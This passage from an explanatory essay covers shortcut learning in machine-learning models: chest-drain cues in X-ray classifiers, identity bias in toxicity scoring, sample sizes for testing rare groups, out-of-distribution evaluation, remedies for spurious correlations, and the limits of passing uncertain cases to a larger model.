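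The shortcut may not account for the whole gap, because untreated collapses may also be smaller and harder to see. The labels are also a problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that they came from radiology reports and that nobody verified them image by image. Some images labelled positive were taken after treatment, and if the lung had already re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible sign that agrees with the label.

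Still, there is direct evidence that pneumothorax detectors use chest drains as a cue. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models on two datasets assigned pneumothorax higher confidence when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition.

### A moderation service in use

Perspective API, a service from Alphabet's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores online comments for toxicity. According to its research page, it uses Charformer, a compact multilingual text model. The page also lists research showing that models distilled from large language models often have hidden drawbacks, especially identity-related bias.

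*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited Perspective and four other commercial services, and reports that such services over-moderate and under-moderate speech about groups. It also cites earlier evidence that Perspective flags too many comments from LGBTQIA+ communities and too much counter-speech (speech that opposes hate).

A shortcut could produce both kinds of error. If words for a group often appear in abusive comments, a classifier can learn to treat those words as a sign of abuse. It will then flag harmless comments that mention the group and miss abuse that doesn't name it.

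An outside audit of the scores a service returns can show that the service makes these errors, but not how much the model's size contributes to them. Measuring that would require comparing the model with a larger one trained on the same comments. Results on chosen test comments also don't give the error rate on a particular platform, where the mix of comments may be quite different.

### Tests that can reveal a shortcut

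When testers know which groups matter, they can measure error on each. Oakden-Rayner's team did this for a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the femur. Error rates can also differ between groups because their cases differ. If one hospital's patients have more subtle fractures, the error rate there will be higher even if the model detects each type of fracture equally well at every hospital. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure* controls for this by sampling the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group.

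This test can't find a group that nobody has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that performance can also drop because of how a machine acquired an image, which clinical records often leave out. Unrecorded groups can be looked for by reading through the errors, as the radiologist did, or by using software to cluster the images by the model's internal features and comparing error rates between clusters. On CXR14, clustering produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of the pneumothorax cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, it separated the known subgroups poorly.

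Testers who suspect that a model relies on a particular cue can change only that cue. For a moderation model, they could replace the name of one group with another in the same comment. If the score changes a lot, the model is using the name. Images are harder to test this way, because an edited picture may look unfamiliar enough to cause errors by itself. With X-rays, testers can instead compare the model's scores for patients with and without a drain who have the same diagnosis, though those patients may differ in other ways too.

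Comparing a small model with a larger one can help testers find cases worth examining. Suppose the small model makes 60 errors on 1,000 examples and the larger one makes 50. The net difference is 10, but there may be 40 examples that only the small model gets wrong and 30 that only the larger one gets wrong. Reading those 40 may reveal a pattern, such as a missing drain or an unusual dialect. Testers also need to train a second copy of the small model to know how much disagreement to expect from retraining alone. The comparison misses every error that the two models share, including those caused by a shortcut that both have learned.

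### How many rare cases a test needs

If a model's true error rate on a group is $\varepsilon$, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* independent cases is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The highest error rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

$$\varepsilon_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for all but very small *n*.

| Minority cases tested, no errors | Error rate still possible | Random cases needed if the minority is 5% of the data |
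|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 40 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60,000 |

A perfect score on 50 minority cases therefore still allows an error rate of about 6%. Collecting minority cases deliberately takes fewer images than sampling at random, but someone has to know which cases to look for.

The uncertainty is larger when a model makes some errors than when it makes none. The hip-fracture test included 38 subtle fractures, and the model missed about four. That result is consistent with a true miss rate from about 3% to 25%.

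The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the model will process in use. Fifty X-rays from ten patients contain less information than fifty from fifty different patients. If testers found a group by looking through the errors, they need new cases to measure its error rate, because they chose the group for its bad results.

### When other datasets share the shortcut

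Developers often test a model on data from another source, assuming that a shortcut will stop working there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this assumption on models that answer a question by marking a phrase in a passage. They used five models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and trained others themselves. The five had over 2.4 million downloads a month in total. All the models were trained on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset.

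The researchers examined five known shortcuts, such as picking a phrase close to words from the question. For each one, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut answers correctly and those that it doesn't. A model's reliance on the shortcut is the relative drop in accuracy between them:

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{A_{\text{works}}-A_{\text{fails}}}{A_{\text{works}}}$$

If a model gets 90% of the first kind right and 81% of the second, its reliance is 10%.

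They then ranked the models by average reliance and by accuracy on each dataset, and compared the rankings using *Kendall's τ*. This is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. The last column of the table gives the average reliance of a new model trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by reliance (τ) | Reliance of a model trained on it |
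|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA.)

A τ of 0.09 means that ranking models by their accuracy on NaturalQuestions put only about 55% of pairs in the correct order of reliance on shortcuts, little better than chance. Ranking them by accuracy on SQuAD's own validation set put 85% in the correct order, but this set had an advantage because the researchers measured reliance on the same questions. The most accurate model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

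Models trained on the other datasets used the same shortcuts, two of them about five times as much as the SQuAD model did. When a shortcut also works on the new data, a model that depends on it loses no accuracy and may gain some. But TriviaQA was both the best test and one of the worst training sets, so shared shortcuts can't explain all the differences. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual text formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also affected the scores. Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty with purpose-built test sets like HANS.

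### What the remedies require

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five remedies under conditions that a hospital with little data might face. In eight of their nine cases, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 800 images, with 8 from each minority group. The 200 validation images included 2 from each of these groups. The tasks included recognising smiles in images where a watermark revealed the label, and finding cancer in tissue images where colour differences between two hospitals revealed it. The ninth case used a somewhat larger set of ovarian follicle images.

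Before any correction, seven of the nine networks correctly classified every minority image in their training data. Four networks had worst-group accuracy below 10% on new images, and three of those had perfect training accuracy. One cancer model scored 99% on its validation images and 9.2% on its worst test group.

Two of the remedies, retraining the last layer and GroupDRO, appear earlier in this account. Two others first find the direction *v* in the network's features that corresponds to the cue. *P-ClArC* removes that direction by replacing an image's features *a* with

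$$a'=a-v\,v^{\top}(a-z)$$

where *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average for images without the cue. Every image then has the same value along *v*, so the later layers can't use the cue. *RR-ClArC* instead fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along *v*.

The fifth method, *CFKD*, alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction. An expert then judges whether the correct label has also changed. If it hasn't, the network was using an irrelevant feature, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

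| Remedy | Main requirements | Worst-group accuracy, averaged here over nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.3% |
| New last layer | group labels for a balanced set, a few passes of training | 35.8% |
| GroupDRO | group labels for all data, often hundreds of passes | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | cue labels for some images, at most 25 passes | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | cue labels for some images, sometimes over 200 passes | 60.5% |
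| CFKD | an image generator and an expert, no group labels | 63.4% |

The comparison favours CFKD, which Bender helped develop. The researchers replaced the human expert with a model trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. A person would have had to judge about 4,000 altered images for each set of 1,000. In one of the cancer cases, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

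Retraining the last layer was at a disadvantage because in most cases it used 32 training images that the networks had usually memorised already, which left almost no loss to learn from. On the follicles, where it had 372 images and the network had not fitted them all, it gave the highest worst-group accuracy of any method, 70.8%.

Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the group labels automatically, by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. This worked reliably only when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. On CelebA, it grouped some pictures by background colour instead of gender, the intended cue. Settings were also hard to choose, because with two validation images per minority group, a poor model could look perfect by luck.

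Fazla and Hashemi select training examples without using group labels. They train one model to exaggerate the shortcut and a second to learn what the first one misses. For each example, they average each model's loss over all of training, which takes less compute than the memorisation score it replaces. An example with a high average loss in the shortcut model is probably an exception to the shortcut. The method selects these examples first, then fills any remaining places according to how hard the core feature is to learn. They then train a new model on the selection with ERM.

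| Dataset | All data, average / worst group | Selected 10%, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.0% / 81.2% | 92.8% / 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 76.0% / 56.6% | 91.8% / 83.4% |
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | 87.3% / 73.2% | 85.0% / 79.4% |
| City and country cars (UrbanCars) | 83.3% / 66.0% | 86.9% / 84.3% |

A random 10% of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.2%, so the gain came from the choice of pictures. Ten per cent is about 480 pictures, enough to include all 240 exceptions and as many others. The result therefore resembles subsampling, and a random 10% balanced using group labels did about as well, at 92.7%. The method saves the work of labelling, but it requires two extra training runs and lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 5 points. It may also select mislabelled examples, since they produce high losses too.

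Other remedies suit language models. One is a product of experts, which needs a weak helper model and retraining. Another is chain-of-thought prompting, which needs neither but gave only modest gains. If a small model has never learned a rare task, including examples of that task more often in its training data may help more than any change to its last layer.

### When a small model is worth choosing

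A small model answers faster and costs less to run and retrain, so its developers can do more tests. If it fits on a phone, the user's data need not leave the device. A small distilled model may also reproduce less of its training text, as Borkar and colleagues found.

Against these benefits stands weaker coverage of rare cases. Let $w_g$ be group *g*'s share of cases in use and $H_g$ the cost of an error on that group. The expected extra cost of errors per case is then

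$$\sum_g w_g\,\big(\varepsilon_g^{\text{small}}-\varepsilon_g^{\text{large}}\big)\,H_g$$

Suppose a small and a large model differ in accuracy only on a group that makes up 2% of cases, where the small one is wrong 40% of the time and the large one 15%. If a mistake costs $200, the small model adds $1 per case, probably far more than it saves in computing. If the task is sorting holiday photographs and a mistake costs a cent, the extra cost is negligible. The larger model isn't always more accurate on such groups, so both error rates have to be measured.

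### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A common compromise is to let the small model handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a larger model or a person. This cuts average error at little cost, but it is less effective against errors caused by a shortcut.

In the two-feature model from the discussion of easy features, with a 5% minority, the trained network is 95% confident in the shortcut's answer, even when the shortcut is wrong. A rule that hands off cases below 90% confidence would therefore catch none of those errors.

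An invented example shows the same tendency, though real models are less uniform. A small model handles 1,000 cases and passes the 100 with the least certain predictions to a larger model that is always right.

| Group | Cases | Errors before | Cases passed on | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Minority | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The average error rate falls from 5% to 2%, and every remaining error is in the minority group. If the small model was right on 10 of the 20 minority cases it passed on, it was right on only 10 of the 30 it kept, an accuracy of 33%, compared with 40% on all 50.

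Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured this effect in models that may decline to answer. For a confidence threshold *t*, they computed each group's accuracy on the cases that the model still answers:

$$A_g(t)=\Pr\big(h(x)=y\mid g,\ \text{confidence}\ge t\big)$$

Average accuracy rose with the confidence threshold on all five datasets, but on CelebA accuracy on the worst group fell, because the model was more likely to be wrong about those pictures when it was more confident. Results for the worst group were mixed on Waterbirds, on toxic comments, and on chest X-rays where tubes and other devices were the spurious feature. On MultiNLI, when the model answered only half of all cases, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

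These experiments measured only the answers that a model kept. Passing a case to the larger model still helps if that model is more accurate on it, even when accuracy on the remaining cases falls. The danger is that people trust the confident answers more because the system has a safeguard. When Jones and colleagues trained with GroupDRO, which made accuracy more equal across groups before any cases were declined, declining uncertain cases improved accuracy in every group.

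Developers can also hand off cases for reasons other than low confidence. A hospital that knows about the chest-drain shortcut could send every X-ray without a drain to a radiologist, although that may be most of its X-rays. For unknown shortcuts, a service can have people check a random sample of confident answers. If it handles 100,000 cases a month and 5% belong to a minority group, a 1% sample will include about 50 cases from that group. If the model's error rate on them is 40%, about 20 will be wrong, which is enough for a reviewer to notice a pattern. A larger model is a less reliable reviewer than a person because it may use the same shortcut, as BERT-base often did on HANS.
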